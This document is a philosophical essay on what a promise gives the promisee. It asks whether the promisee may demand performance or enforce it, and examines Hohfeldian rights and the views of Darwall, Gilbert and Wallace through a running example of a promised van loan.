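# Promises: standing to demand performance and the right to enforce it

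## What a promise gives the person to whom it is made

In a promise, one person (the promisor) takes on a duty to another (the promisee) by telling them so. Anyone else is a bystander. Philosophers have written a great deal about why promises bind. A narrower question is what the promisee may do when the promisor backs out, including whether he may go beyond insisting and make her perform, or have someone else make her. Contract law has answers for commercial bargains, but for a favour between friends the question is mostly moral. It also arises when a company publishes a pledge about its own conduct, as developers of artificial intelligence have done with their safety frameworks.

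On Monday Ana promises to lend Ben her van on Saturday, free of charge, so that he can move his furniture to a new flat. Cara, a friend of both, overhears. On Friday Ana tells Ben that she has changed her mind. The van runs fine and she doesn't need it on Saturday, but she would just rather not lend it.

If Ana has promised to lend Ben the van, Ben can insist on having it, or he can release Ana and so end her duty. If she lets him down, he can complain, ask her to make amends (by paying towards a hire van, say), and later forgive her. If Cara, a third party, tells Ana to forget about the promise, Ana still has to lend Ben the van. Nor can Cara forgive Ana for letting Ben down. De Kenessey (2024) explains in *Two concepts of directed obligation* that forgiving someone means giving up one's resentment, and resentment is the reaction of the person who suffered the wrong. Cara can feel indignant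 on Ben's behalf and get over it, but forgiveness would still have to come from Ben.

Only Ben can release Ana or forgive her, but philosophers disagree about whether only he can demand the van. De Kenessey allows that a bystander may fittingly demand that a wrongdoer stop, speaking for the victim or perhaps for the moral community, and he is not sure that the bystander's demand differs in any deep way from the victim's own. Nascimento (2025), in *On the normative impact of demanding, a hohfeldian interpretation*, holds the stricter view that only the person to whom Ana owes the van can demand it, and everyone else can at most ask or exhort.

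### Claims, liberties and powers

People use the word "right" for several different things that Ben and Ana have. Wesley Hohfeld, an American legal theorist of the early twentieth century, separated them, and most philosophers of rights still use his terms. Under the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* (2005), Ben has a claim, or claim-right, that Ana lend him the van if and only if Ana has a duty to Ben to lend it. Ben's claim and Ana's duty are a single relation between them.

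A liberty, which Hohfeld called a privilege, is the absence of a duty. Before Monday Ana was at liberty to leave the van in her drive all weekend. She gave up that liberty toward Ben when she made him the promise. She still has it toward Cara, because she has no duty to Cara to lend anyone anything. A liberty does not by itself give other people a duty to let its holder exercise it. Ben is at liberty to park in the empty space outside his new flat, but so is every other driver, and one who gets there first does him no wrong.

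A power is the ability to change somebody's claims, duties or liberties, including one's own. Ana used a power when she promised, because she gave Ben a new claim. Ben would use one if he released her. Hohfeld's fourth term, immunity, applies when another person lacks such a power. Ben has an immunity because Ana had the power to make the promise but has no power to unmake it. When she tells him on Friday that she has changed her mind, she is only informing him, and his claim remains.

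According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most theorists would accept Joseph Raz's idea that a claim gives the person it is held against an exclusionary reason, which is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. If Raz is right and I promise to check your houseplants, my reluctance doesn't count as even a small reason not to do it. I may still break the promise for something serious enough.

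Ana's duty is directed, meaning that she owes the van to a particular person, Ben. If she keeps it back, she wrongs him, and other things being equal she then owes him an apology and some compensation. Many other duties are not directed. Well-off people plausibly have a duty to give to charity, but they do not owe the money to any particular person, and someone who gives nothing does wrong without wronging anybody in particular. Nascimento uses a similar contrast as his test: the poor may ask or even beg the rich for charity, but they cannot demand it as a creditor can demand payment.

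Could Ana wrong Cara as well? Suppose Cara had booked a van as a surprise for Ben, then cancelled it and lost her deposit when she overheard Ana's offer. On the usual view, a person can wrong only those to whom she owes a duty, so Cara has no complaint against Ana. Nicolas Cornell has argued against this view with the case of someone who overhears a lie, acts on it and comes to harm. He thinks the liar wronged the eavesdropper too, even though the liar owed honesty to somebody else. If he is right about lies, anyone who thinks promises are different would need to argue why.

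If Ana's child falls ill on Saturday morning and she needs the van to get to hospital, she ought to break her promise. De Kenessey argues that Ben's claim survives, which is why Ana still owes him an explanation and perhaps some help with the cost of a hire van. But he can't fittingly demand that she leave her child and bring him the van, or resent her for staying. On this account, a person can keep a claim to something while losing the standing to demand it. Margaret Gilbert disagrees, holding that a promisee may demand performance even when the promisor ought, all things considered, to do something else. Both would agree that Ben can demand the van in the original case, because Ana's reason on Friday is so poor.

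### Why the right is Ben's

Two long-established accounts of what a right does for its holder explain differently why the right to the van is Ben's and not Cara's.

Will theorists hold that a right gives its holder control over another person's duty. H. L. A. Hart called the right-holder "a small scale sovereign", and promises fit that description. Ben has a right because he decides whether Ana's duty stands, while Cara has none because she has no say in it. The standard objection is that the theory leaves out too many right-holders. If Ana had promised a two-year-old nephew a day at the beach, he could not release her or hold her to it, so on the will theory he would have no right to the trip. Infants, animals and people in a coma would also have no right against torture. Will theorists can reply that a guardian exercises control on the child's behalf, but Valentini (2023) points out in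 *Rethinking moral claim rights* that the guardian then has the control and so, by the theory's own definition, the right. The theory also can't recognise rights that nobody can waive, and most people think the right not to be a slave is one of them.

Interest theorists start from what is good for the right-holder. In Raz's version, a person has a right when some aspect of his well-being is reason enough to put somebody else under a duty. Ben has an interest in getting his furniture moved. He may also have an interest in being able to form bonds of this kind with other people at all, which is how David Owens understands promising. The nephew poses no problem for this theory, since he has interests like anyone else. The standard objection is that a person's rights don't always match his interests. Suppose Cara is moving into the flat with Ben and half of the furniture is hers. She stands to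 lose as much as he does if Ana doesn't bring the van, yet Ana promised her nothing. A person can also have a right to something he has little interest in. Valentini's example is an ugly ornament, a present from a cousin, which its owner has put at the bottom of a closet and forgotten. The owner has next to no interest in it, but it would still be wrong for a visitor to take it. Similarly, if Ben's uncle offers him a bigger van on Friday night, Ben may stop caring about Ana's, but she still owes it to him until he releases her. An interest theorist can reasonably reply that Ben has a general interest in deciding such things for himself, though this brings the theory much closer to the one it was meant to replace.

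Neither theory settles whether Ben may use force. A will theorist can say that Ben controls whether Ana's duty continues but deny that he may control Ana. An interest theorist can say that Ben's interest in a cheap and easy move is weighty enough to bind Ana to her word, but not nearly weighty enough to let anyone wrench the keys out of her hand. The step from demanding to enforcing is easy to miss. Valentini's summary of the will theory, for example, lists the power to "demand/enforce" performance among the right-holder's powers, although Ben might have one of these powers without the other.

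### From a reminder to a lawsuit

Eskens (2024), in *Expressive Duties Are Demandable and Enforceable*, offers working definitions that distinguish demanding that someone do her duty from enforcing that duty. To demand it is to press her by addressing her in a way that does not invite refusal, with at least an implied threat of blame if she refuses. To enforce it is to press her by compulsion, which for Eskens includes physical force, deception and coercion, where coercion means threatening something more serious than blame. A demand works by influencing how the other person thinks about her options, while enforcement changes the options themselves by making refusal harder or its consequences worse.

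Eskens regards both demanding and compelling performance as wrong unless something justifies them. A demand is a presumptuous way to talk to another adult, and compulsion on its face violates the other person's rights. To justify either, a person needs good evidence that the other will probably not do her duty, as well as standing for that particular act. Ben has the evidence because Ana announced her refusal. If she had spent Friday filling the tank for him, a demand would have been out of place. Nascimento accordingly takes the announced refusal to be the clearest case for demanding.

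Nascimento proposes that a demand gives Ana a new reason to reconsider a decision she has already made, and then counts as a further reason to lend the van when she reconsiders. She may still decide against it. He denies that demanding is a power in Hohfeld's sense, because the demand doesn't create Ana's duty, which has existed since Monday.

With these definitions in hand, Ben's possible responses run roughly from mild to severe:

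1. He reminds Ana of what she said on Monday. Cara could do the same.
2. He demands the van.
3. He rebukes Ana once she refuses, which delivers the blame that the demand implied.
4. He refuses future dealings with her. She can forget about borrowing his tools. This may cost Ana something, but Ben never had a duty to lend her his tools, so he is using a liberty he had all along.
5. He takes the van, using the spare key that he knows she keeps under a flowerpot. Ana never performs in this case. Ben gets the use of the van over her refusal.
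6. He threatens harm, for instance by telling her that he will smash the windscreen unless she hands over the keys.
7. He sues, and asks a court to do the compelling.

Suing belongs at the end, even though it is more civilised than smashing a windscreen, because a court's order is backed by the force of the state. It also differs in kind from a demand. The legal philosopher Alf Ross, whose view Nascimento discusses, thought that anyone may urge a debtor to pay but only the creditor can sue. Brazilian law has a formal step short of suing, the notification, by which one party can call on another to do what he believes she owes him. A notification need not have any legal effect of its own and serves mostly as evidence if a lawsuit follows.

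Ben has standing to demand the van, but it remains open whether he also has a right to take it, threaten Ana, or sue her. Ana could be compelled to hand over the van, and it would move the furniture just as well, whereas compulsion might spoil an apology or an expression of thanks.

Some philosophers come close to making the right to enforce a promise part of the definition of standing to demand performance. John Skorupski holds that a demand implies permission to compel performance or exact compensation. Stephen Darwall treats the standing to demand as an authority that one person has over another, and says that it "perhaps" includes coercive measures. Hart tied the idea of a right to the question of when one person may limit another's freedom. In *What is a Right?* (2025), Setiya argues that when one person has a claim-right that another do something, the other's lack of consent is no reason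 against making her do it. On that view, Ana's "no" gives Ben no reason to leave the flowerpot alone, though the risk of a fight might. Gilbert, by contrast, explains the claim without mentioning force. In *Rights and Demands* (2025), she treats Ana's duty to Ben as equivalent to his standing to demand the van, and she traces that standing to a commitment they made together.

For John Stuart Mill, a person's having a right to something means that society ought to protect him in having it, whether by law or by education and opinion. Brink (2023), in *Two Conceptions of Rights*, observes that this link between rights and enforcement is a substantive claim, since one might recognise rights that nobody ought to enforce in some circumstances. Even if Mill is right, Ben may not be entitled to legal enforcement, because opinion is among Mill's means of protection and it could be enough that all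 their friends think badly of Ana.

Ana promised to lend Ben her van on Saturday, and she has not handed it over. Like everyone else, Ben has a duty to her not to drive it away without her permission. To take it rightfully, he needs what Hohfeld calls a liberty, which means that this duty must have lapsed. But it isn't obvious that a claim to be lent a thing removes the duty not to seize it. A person may sometimes take what belongs to someone else. Joel Feinberg described a hiker, caught in a blizzard, who breaks into a locked cabin and burns the furniture to stay alive. The danger justifies the hiker, who had no promise from the owner. Ben is in no danger, so if he may take the van, it must be because of the promise.

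A liberty to enforce the promise might not be enough for Ben either. A full enforcement right combines a liberty to enforce a duty with a claim that the person who owes the duty not interfere. If Ben had only the liberty, he would do no wrong by reaching for the spare key, but Ana would not wrong him further by getting to it first.

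## Standing to demand as authority between persons

In *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006) and later papers, the moral philosopher Stephen Darwall argues that a person with a claim has authority over someone else's conduct in that one matter, much as a sergeant has authority over a private, but without the difference in rank. On this theory, Ben may demand the van because he has such authority, and he uses it by making the demand. Darwall calls this authority second-personal because people use it by addressing one another as "you".

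### The trodden foot

Suppose a man is standing on your foot. In *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint*, Darwall (2007) compares two ways of giving him a reason to move. One is to get him to see that you are in pain, and hope that he wants it to stop. Pain is bad, and he is well placed to end yours, but anyone else who could move his foot would have the same reason to do so. You wouldn't have to speak to him, since a grimace might be enough.

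The other way is to tell him to get off, which relies on your authority to decide who stands on your foot. He can't accept this reason without accepting that authority, and if he accepts that, he must also accept that you will have grounds for complaint if he stays.

A man might keep off other people's feet without recognising anyone's authority. Darwall imagines someone who treats "never step on feet" as a supremely important rule but thinks he answers to nobody for following it. He would keep off your feet out of respect for the rule, which in Darwall's view is not respect for you. Stern (2014), in *Darwall on Second-Personal Ethics*, counts three reasons in the example, of which only the last is second-personal: your pain is bad, stepping on feet is wrong, and you are entitled to demand that the man move.

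Knowing what someone ought to do does not give a person this authority either. In an example of Darwall's that Stern reports, an expert in Chinese cooking can't insist that you follow her instructions, even though you would make a better dinner if you did. Likewise, Cara may be an excellent judge of what Ana will later wish she had done with her Saturday, but that does not give Cara a say over the van.

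On Friday, Ben can tell Ana that hire vans are expensive and that his sofa won't fit in a taxi. Those were reasons to lend him the van before she promised it, and they apply to anybody with a van to spare. When he demands the van, he relies instead on the standing Ana gave him when she promised it on Monday.

### Four notions that define one another

Darwall defines four notions in terms of each other. Put in terms of Ben and Ana, they are:

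- **Authority.** Ben has authority over Ana if and only if she has a second-personal reason to comply with his valid demands and is responsible to him for complying.
- **Responsibility.** Ana is responsible to Ben if and only if he has the authority to make some valid demand of her, which gives her a second-personal reason to comply.
- **Valid demand.** A demand is valid if it lies within Ben's authority over Ana, so that she has a second-personal reason to comply with it and some responsibility to him for doing so.
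- **Second-personal reason.** Ana has such a reason if it consists in, or derives from, a valid demand by someone with authority over her, to whom she is accountable for complying.

Darwall deliberately defines these notions in terms of one another. He thinks no argument can derive any of them from premises that leave them all out. For example, even if the move would go better with Ana's van and everyone would be happier as a result, it would not follow that Ben has any authority to demand it.

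A circle of definitions can't establish who has authority over whom. Someone who doubts that a promise gives Ben any authority will learn only that he should doubt the other three notions too. Darwall (2006), in *Morality from the second-person standpoint*, therefore starts from what people presuppose when they make demands. He argues that anyone who addresses a claim to another person as legitimate presupposes that he has the standing to address it, that it gives the other a reason that depends on that standing, and that the other is answerable to him. He must also suppose that the other person can recognise the authority and hold herself to the demand, or there would be no point in addressing it to her. Darwall concludes that people who make demands of one another are committed to treating each other as having the same basic authority. If Ana and Ben already have this authority, it is less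 puzzling that one of them can give the other a little more of it by promising.

There is still a puzzle about timing. Ana has owed Ben the van since Monday, but he doesn't demand it until Friday. If demands create second-personal reasons, what reason did she have on Thursday? *Rights and the second-person standpoint*, a critical paper on this account, alleges a paradox, since Darwall holds both that addressing someone gives her reasons she would otherwise lack and that all moral obligation works this way. A sergeant's order plainly creates a new reason, but the duty to keep off other people's feet seems to exist before anyone demands it.

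Darwall (2013) argues in *Bipolar Obligation* that having a right depends on having the authority to make a demand, whether or not you have made it. If you had to make the demand first, you would have no right against people stepping on your feet until you told them not to. He adds that some moral demands are in force whether or not any particular person makes them. Calling something a demand when nobody need have made it is a little odd, but the idea is familiar from law, where a statute can require things of people even when no official is addressing them.

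### Feinberg on claiming

Joel Feinberg had already connected rights with claiming. He imagined Nowheresville, a society whose people have no notion of a right. As Darwall describes it, people there might think it wrong to step on someone's foot unless she doesn't mind. But they would treat her not minding as one more fact to take into account, not as permission, because they have no idea that the decision is hers.

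If Ana and Ben lived in Nowheresville, Ana might still think it wrong not to bring the van, and might think it stopped being wrong once Ben no longer wanted it. But Ben could not release her, and if she failed to turn up he could not complain as the person she had let down. Feinberg thought that claiming is what "gives rights their special moral significance", because a person who can claim things from others can look them in the eye as an equal. Darwall extends this view. He thinks that consenting, releasing and forgiving depend on the same kind of authority as claiming, and that people can use such authority only in dealing with one another.

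### Ben's authority and Cara's

In *Bipolar Obligation*, Darwall distinguishes individual authority from representative authority. Ben has individual authority because Ana owes the van to him, and he may choose whether to use it. Everyone has representative authority to hold Ana to her duties, as a member of the moral community. This includes Cara, Ben, and Ana herself. Representative authority is not discretionary, so Cara cannot decide on the community's behalf that Ana need not do her duty.

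Darwall connects this distinction with the one between Ben's resentment and Cara's indignation. The British philosopher P. F. Strawson thought that anyone who feels either emotion implicitly demands something of the person it is directed at. Darwall agrees, and says that blame comes with an "RSVP", meaning that it calls for an answer. Contempt and disgust are different, because one can despise somebody without expecting any answer.

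He finds the same division in law. If a builder breaks a contract with a customer, she decides whether to sue, and the state generally has no right to sue for her if she doesn't want to. If the builder assaults her, the prosecutor may bring a case even if she wants to drop the matter. Cara's position is like the prosecutor's, except that nobody has given her the power to punish.

On this account Cara may blame Ana for backing out. She would be adding her voice to a demand that the moral community makes of everybody, not demanding the van as something Ana owed to her. She couldn't agree to accept a smaller van, or tell Ana that Sunday would do just as well. In his notes Darwall allows that Ben arguably has standing to voice his resentment to Ana, while Cara does not necessarily have standing to voice her blame. So Cara might be right to blame Ana but lack the standing to tell her so. He also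 leaves room for the objection that people who have violated such demands themselves have lost the authority to blame others. These qualifications put him closer than he first appears to Nascimento, who lets bystanders only ask or exhort, and to Gilbert, who doubts that just anyone may demand that others act morally.

### From wronging Ben to doing wrong

Darwall also argues that Ben could not have his authority unless Cara had hers. He thinks that if Ana wrongs Ben by withholding the van, her act is also wrong as such, at least other things being equal. Like Mill, he holds that an act is wrong only if people could rightly blame someone who did it without an excuse. If so, every binding promise gives bystanders some standing, whatever the promisor and promisee had in mind.

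He reaches this conclusion by asking what it would take for a wrongdoer to accept a complaint. Suppose Ben complains to Ana on Saturday evening. She could let him talk until he runs out of things to say, or put up with his anger to keep the weekend quiet, without accepting that his complaint is legitimate. To accept that, she has to think that he is right to resent her, and so that she is to blame. But then she is blaming herself, and she can't do that simply as Ben would, because she isn't the one whose sofa is still on the pavement. She has to judge her conduct as anyone might, including Cara. So by accepting Ben's authority to complain, Ana relies on an authority that everybody shares.

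Darwall's own, grimmer example concerns Robert Mugabe, then president of Zimbabwe, and the dissidents who were beaten under his rule. To acknowledge their complaints properly, Darwall says, Mugabe would have to feel guilty, not merely listen to them or accept their anger as an unwelcome consequence.

The argument would not persuade everyone. Friedrich Nietzsche thought that debts were older than morality, and he did not object to them. In his view, an unpaid creditor would be angry and might retaliate, and the debtor should expect this but had no reason to feel guilty. Darwall replies that such debts are not directed moral duties, because leaving them unpaid doesn't morally wrong the creditor. That is fair, but then the argument works only for people who already believe that Ana would wrong Ben, though most people do believe this about broken promises.

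### Wallace's opposite order

R. Jay Wallace, another American moral philosopher, suggested in a 2007 review of Darwall's book that the relation between the two parties comes before the authority to make demands, rather than the reverse. Ana owes Ben the van, which gives him a privileged basis for complaint, and talk of his authority to make demands makes sense only against that background. Wallace's account doesn't require bystanders to have any general authority. In a passage that Darwall quotes, Wallace says that when he is indignant about Mugabe's treatment of his opponents, he assumes that Mugabe had good reason to treat them humanely, but that this reason doesn't come from Wallace's own authority, and that if anyone's authority matters, it is the opponents'.

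Wallace later developed this approach into a general theory in *The Moral Nexus* (2019). As de Kenessey explains it, the theory bases directed duties on people's interests, which give them grounds to object to principles that would permit others to treat them in certain ways. Ben, for instance, could presumably object to a principle that let people break promises whenever they liked. His objection would count because the interests at stake are his, which is why the duty is owed to him.

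Darwall agrees that Ana's reason to bring the van doesn't come from Cara's personal authority. But he thinks Wallace needs to explain what Cara is doing when she blames Ana. If Cara has no authority at all, then perhaps she is only pointing out that Ana owes Ben a van, which Ana already knows. Or else she is pressuring Ana without any authority to do so. Wallace can't comfortably say the first, because he had argued in earlier work that we hold people to demands when we feel emotions like indignation. The second would make blame a kind of bullying. Darwall concludes that Cara must have an authority of her own.

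But Cara could instead be speaking for Ben, as de Kenessey allows. Her authority would then be borrowed, like that of someone who rings a landlord for a tenant. Darwall's argument doesn't rule this out. If Ben were embarrassed and asked Cara to stay out of it, without releasing Ana from her promise, Cara would have to stop if she had been speaking for him. If she has representative authority, she may go on blaming Ana, just as a prosecutor may go ahead against the victim's wishes. Most people would probably want Cara to drop the matter of the van, but they would not want her to keep quiet about a beating because the victim had asked her to. Borrowed authority may therefore be enough for small promises between friends, even if Darwall is right about graver wrongs.

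### Does Ana still owe the van to Ben?

If Ben's authority depends on everyone's, Ana may no longer seem to owe the van to him in particular. Suppose she brings it on Saturday only because everybody could rightly blame her if she didn't. Ben gets his furniture moved, but he might be annoyed to learn that her reason for coming had so little to do with him.

Darwall makes a similar complaint about rule consequentialism, the view that people ought to follow whichever rules would do the most good. Such rules would no doubt let promisees release promisors and complain to them, but he objects that Ana's basic duty would be to follow the rules, and she would owe Ben nothing except in the sense that the rules mention him. One could say much the same about Darwall's own theory, with the moral community's demand in place of the rules.

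He can reply that one thing may depend on another without being reducible to it. Buying, for example, requires a seller, but it is not a kind of selling. With a promise, the community's demand also depends on Ben. If Ben rings Ana to say that he has found another van, she no longer has to bring hers, and Cara can no longer blame her for not bringing it.

This reply secures Ben's control over the duty. It does less to show that Ana has a reason to bring the van for Ben's sake, because releasing her, insisting and forgiving all presuppose the duty. Darwall does say that violating Ben's right is a distinct reason against keeping the van back, tied to Ben's own authority. But Darwall may not need everyone else's authority to support that reason. Ana must be able to see for herself that Ben's complaint is justified, but perhaps for that she needs only a point of view she shares with Ben, based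 on their promise and their friendship, and not one she shares with all of humanity. Darwall moves rather quickly from the first to the second.

### Claims without demands, and demands without claims

Darwall holds that an act violates a directed duty if and only if it would warrant the other person's resentment when done without excuse. De Kenessey thinks this treats two relations as one. In the constraint relation, Ben's claim gives Ana a weighty reason to bring the van, even if breaking the promise would do somewhat more good. In the accountability relation, Ben may fittingly demand the van, resent Ana for keeping it and decide whether to forgive her. His claim is one of the things Ana must weigh in deciding what to do, but whether he can fittingly demand the van depends on the result of that weighing.

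That is why, on de Kenessey's view, Ben keeps his claim but can't demand the van when Ana needs it to take her child to hospital. Darwall can accommodate this case. He notes that courts sometimes award compensation when someone infringes a right blamelessly. He suggests counting a right as infringed if the act would warrant resentment if it were done without excuse *or justification*. Ana has a justification, so she can infringe Ben's right without giving him cause to resent her.

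The reverse case is harder for De Kenessey. He has not promised to ring his mother on her birthday, but if he forgets without excuse, she can resent it, and only she can forgive him. He denies that she has the kind of right to the call that Ben has to the van. If she hated birthdays and did not want a call, he would have no duty to ring. Ana, by contrast, would owe Ben the van until he released her, even if he no longer needed it. De Kenessey says the same about a struggling swimmer, who can demand that a stranger throw him a life preserver because it would save him, not because the stranger has given him a special right to it.

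Darwall could insist that the mother and the swimmer do have claims, which lapse when the help would do them no good. That would save his definition, but the word "claim" would then cover two different things. The difference matters when we ask whether someone may use force. A mother may complain bitterly that her son didn't call, but nobody thinks she may compel him to. So even if Ben has standing to demand the van, it doesn't follow that he may compel Ana to lend it.

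### What the account says about force

Darwall says a right includes the authority to resist, to complain and, "perhaps", to coerce. Resistance can be physical. If the man won't get off your foot, you may push him. But Ben has nothing to resist physically, because Ana has stayed at home with the van in her drive. To get the van, he would have to make her do something or take it himself.

Darwall explains how a threat can differ from mere coercion. A sergeant orders a private to do ten press-ups, sees that he is about to refuse, and reminds him that she may put him in detention. If she has the authority to detain him, she is holding him to an order that he can recognise as binding, whereas without it she is only giving him something to fear, even though the detention would be just as unpleasant. Hart drew this distinction by saying that the law claims to obligate people and not merely to oblige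 them. Darwall adds that our respect for the law differs in kind from a boxer's respect for his opponent's left jab.

The sergeant therefore needs authority both to give the private orders and to detain him, and the army gives her both. Ana's promise gives Ben authority to demand the van, but it may or may not also give him authority to penalise her if she refuses. Without authority to penalise her, he might well get the van by threatening to smash her windscreen, but Ana would be acting out of fear and not because she recognised his claim.

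Darwall also says that sanctions that hold people responsible must rest on grounds that the person sanctioned could reasonably be expected to accept. Ana might accept that she should pay towards a hire van, but it is hard to imagine her accepting the windscreen. He adds that, under the rule of law, victims of injuries have to go through the courts for compensation and may not insist on it personally, although they can decide whether to claim it. This point is about compensation for injuries, though, and a court that makes Ana pay Ben afterwards has not made her lend him the van. One could accept Darwall's whole account of authority and still think that Ben may do no more than complain, or that he may use the spare key.

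## Standing to demand as the product of a joint commitment

Darwall traces Ben's authority over Ana to an authority that people have over one another before anyone promises anything. Margaret Gilbert, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, thinks nobody has explained how such authority arises. In her book *Rights and Demands* (2018), she asks how one person can gain the authority to demand an act of another. On her account, Ben gained it on Monday, when he and Ana jointly committed themselves to a plan in which she lends him the van.

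Gilbert calls what Ben has a demand-right. She regards these three statements as equivalent, so that if one of them is true, they all are:

- Ben has a demand-right against Ana to the loan of the van.
- Ana has a duty to Ben to lend him the van.
- Ben has the standing to demand of Ana that she lend him the van.

A robber who points a gun at you and says "Give me your money!" is making a demand in a loose sense. Gilbert (2015) sets this case aside in *Joint Commitment* because the robber has no standing to demand the money. As she uses the term, standing to demand comes with standing to rebuke someone who doesn't comply. A person may have this standing even when he would not be justified in making the demand, so on Gilbert's account Ben keeps his standing even when Ana needs the van to take her child to hospital.

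Gilbert argues that the best-known theories of rights don't explain the standing to demand. Under some of them, a person can have a right without the standing to demand anything. Others take that standing for granted, as she thinks Hart did when he called the promisee a small-scale sovereign.

### How two people commit each other

Gilbert starts with decisions that people make alone. Sophia decides to have lunch at the Cafe Rosso, absent-mindedly walks the other way, and tells herself off when she notices. She has made a mistake, even if she chose the cafe on a whim. In Gilbert's view, a decision gives a person sufficient reason to act on it, other things being equal, until she changes her mind. Sophia's decision is a commitment that she created by her own will and can cancel whenever she likes.

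It takes at least two parties to make a joint commitment. For example, Bob asks Lily "Shall we dance?" and she says yes. Each has openly shown a readiness to be committed together with the other, and both know this. That is enough to give them a single commitment to dance together, rather than two private ones that happen to match. Because they made it together, neither can cancel it alone unless they have some special understanding.

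Salice and Massin (2025) give Gilbert's definition of a promise in *So Close and Yet So Far*. By this definition, Ana has promised Ben the van if and only if they are jointly committed to endorsing a plan "as a body", the plan specifies something for Ana to do, and they created the commitment openly, by explicit words or signs. Endorsing a plan as a body roughly means acting together as one person with that plan would. When Ana changes her mind on Friday, she cancels any private decision she had made, but her joint commitment with Ben remains.

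Ben's authority to demand the van comes from his part in making that commitment, which he and Ana imposed on themselves together. In one of Gilbert's examples, Marco and a friend have agreed to wait for Roberta at a certain spot. When Marco starts to wander off, the friend tells him not to walk away. If he asks what gives her the right to say so, she can answer that she joined him in committing them both to wait.

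Ana might ask Cara the same question. Cara was listening on Monday, so she knows as well as Ben does what Ana promised. But if Cara demands that Ana hand over the van, Ana can reply that it is none of Cara's business, since Cara had no part in making the commitment. Ana can't say this to Ben, because the promise made it his business. Cara may still think badly of Ana. Gilbert distinguishes demanding from complaining and blaming, so she need not give Cara the general authority that Darwall thinks blame requires.

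Gilbert thinks a demand adds to an existing duty by giving the other person a reason to act whatever her own wishes. Complying with a demand, on her view, means acting at least partly because someone made it. Nascimento objects that Ana's duty had already ruled out her wishes as reasons, so a demand that ruled them out again would be redundant. Carl Wellman thought that a demand makes the duty stricter, because someone who breaks a promise after the promisee has insisted on it shows contempt for him. Nascimento replies that a debtor who flees when his creditor demands payment may be acting out of fear and even respect. Gilbert could accept Nascimento's more modest view, that Ben's demand gives Ana a reason to think again, without changing her account of where Ben's standing comes from.

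### Why Gilbert denies that the duty is moral

Most philosophers would say that Ana has a moral duty to lend the van. Gilbert thinks the duty is real but not moral. One of her reasons is that when someone violates a moral requirement, everybody has the same standing to demand compliance, if anybody does. Ben has a standing that Cara lacks, so his standing must come from something else.

Her other reason concerns immoral promises. Gilbert thinks that every promise creates an obligation simply because it is a promise. Suppose Ana had promised to lend Ben the van for a burglary. All things considered, she ought not to lend it, but on Gilbert's view she would still have an obligation to him, which weightier considerations would override. No moral principle could require her to help with a burglary, so the obligation must be of another kind.

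Neither argument is decisive. A moral principle such as "Do what you promised unless the promisee releases you" can apply to everyone and still give Ben, as the promisee, a special position. The burglary argument rests on a judgment that many people don't share. They would say that Ben never had any claim to a getaway van, though burglars may well complain about each other in those terms.

If Gilbert is right, however, she has an answer to David Hume, who wrote in his *Treatise of Human Nature* that "'tis impossible that we could ever will a new obligation". She replies that Hume had moral obligations in mind, and she agrees that nobody can will those into existence. But people create commitments like Sophia's every day just by deciding to do something. She adds that a promise requires the wills of two people.

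The philosopher Gopal Sreenivasan, who reviewed Gilbert's book in 2019, wanted to hear more about why calling the obligation non-moral makes such a difference. His complaint is fair. Sophia's decision constrains her only as long as she stands by it. By Friday Ana no longer stands by hers, so Gilbert has to explain why she must still lend the van. Gilbert answers that Ana could not cancel the commitment alone. But a sceptic will ask why Ben's refusal to cancel it should matter. Gilbert can't reply that Ben has a right to the van, because the joint commitment was supposed to explain that right.

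### What the promisee has to do

On Gilbert's view, Ben is a co-author of the promise, so he has to accept it and not merely hear it. If Jeremy tells Julia that he will probably call her tonight and she says "I hear you", she has acknowledged his remark without accepting anything. Salice and Massin, who draw on the early twentieth-century German philosopher Adolf Reinach, deny that every promise needs acceptance. In their example, Laura, who has trouble keeping up her jogging, tells her flatmate Sam, "I promise to go for a run at 5 pm", and he carries on washing the dishes without a word. Sam has an online meeting at five and needs her room for it. When he sees that she isn't getting ready, he demands that she go for her run, and Salice and Massin think he is entitled to do so. Raz described a similar case, in which someone promises to visit a patient in hospital the next day and the patient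 listens stone-faced and says nothing.

Gilbert could count silence as acceptance when objecting would have been easy. That works fairly well for Sam, who could have told Laura not to run on his account, but it seems strained for the patient. If a promise can bind without any acceptance, the promisee's standing can't come from having helped to make it.

Release also poses a problem for Gilbert's account. Ben can let Ana off without asking her, but a joint commitment normally takes both parties to cancel. Suppose that Ana, instead of wanting to be let off on Friday, had been looking forward to helping, and Ben rang to say that he had found a bigger van. Her duty would end whether she agreed or not. Gilbert allows for background understandings that let one party cancel alone, and perhaps everyone who makes a promise shares such an understanding. But then an important part of the difference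 between promisee and promisor comes from that understanding, because the joint commitment itself puts Ana and Ben in much the same position.

Gilbert welcomes some of this symmetry. If Laura promises to phone Sam and he accepts but then takes his phone off the hook, she can rebuke him for making the call impossible. Similarly, Ben shouldn't block Ana's drive with his sofa on Saturday morning. This is sensible, but a promisee's duty not to get in the way is much smaller than the promisor's duty to perform.

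### Standing without a joint commitment

Gilbert conjectures that all demand-rights come from joint commitments. Sreenivasan is willing to grant that joint commitments are one source of standing to demand, but doubts they are the only one. His main counterexample is property. Ana owns the van, so everyone else has a duty to her not to drive it away. If a stranger climbs into the driver's seat, she can demand that he get out, though the two have never made a joint commitment. To save the conjecture, Gilbert would need a joint commitment that includes everyone. The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius did base property on a worldwide agreement, and Robert Filmer and John Locke ridiculed him for it.

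Gilbert has a partial reply. She thinks that social rules rest on joint commitments, and owning a van is partly a matter of social rules. If Ana and the stranger live in the same town, both may be parties to a rule that people leave each other's vehicles alone. But a tourist who arrived that morning from a distant country would owe Ana just as much, and he has hardly had time to become a party to the rule. The man standing on your foot is an even harder case for her, because you can tell him to get off whether or not the two of you belong to any society together.

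Sreenivasan also argues that a person may have standing to demand that someone do a duty she owes to somebody else. His mother used to tell him that when he and his brother were toddlers in Germany, strangers would stop her in the park to correct how she looked after them. The strangers evidently thought they had standing to demand that she do her duty as a mother. Even if they were right, it wouldn't follow that she owed it to them to bring up her children properly. Similarly, Locke held that everyone may enforce the law of nature, but he didn't suppose that a debtor owes repayment to everyone.

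Gilbert could answer that if the strangers had standing, they had it as parties to a local rule about looking after children. The mother would then owe it to them to follow the rule, and she would owe her children the care itself. But this answer creates a problem in the bystander case. Most towns have a rule that people should keep their promises. If such rules give everyone standing, Cara can demand that Ana keep her promise to Ben, and Ana can no longer tell her it is none of her business. Gilbert would have to say that Ana owes Cara only respect for the rule, whereas she owes Ben the van. That is a reasonable distinction, but standing to demand the van would then no longer identify the person to whom Ana owes it.

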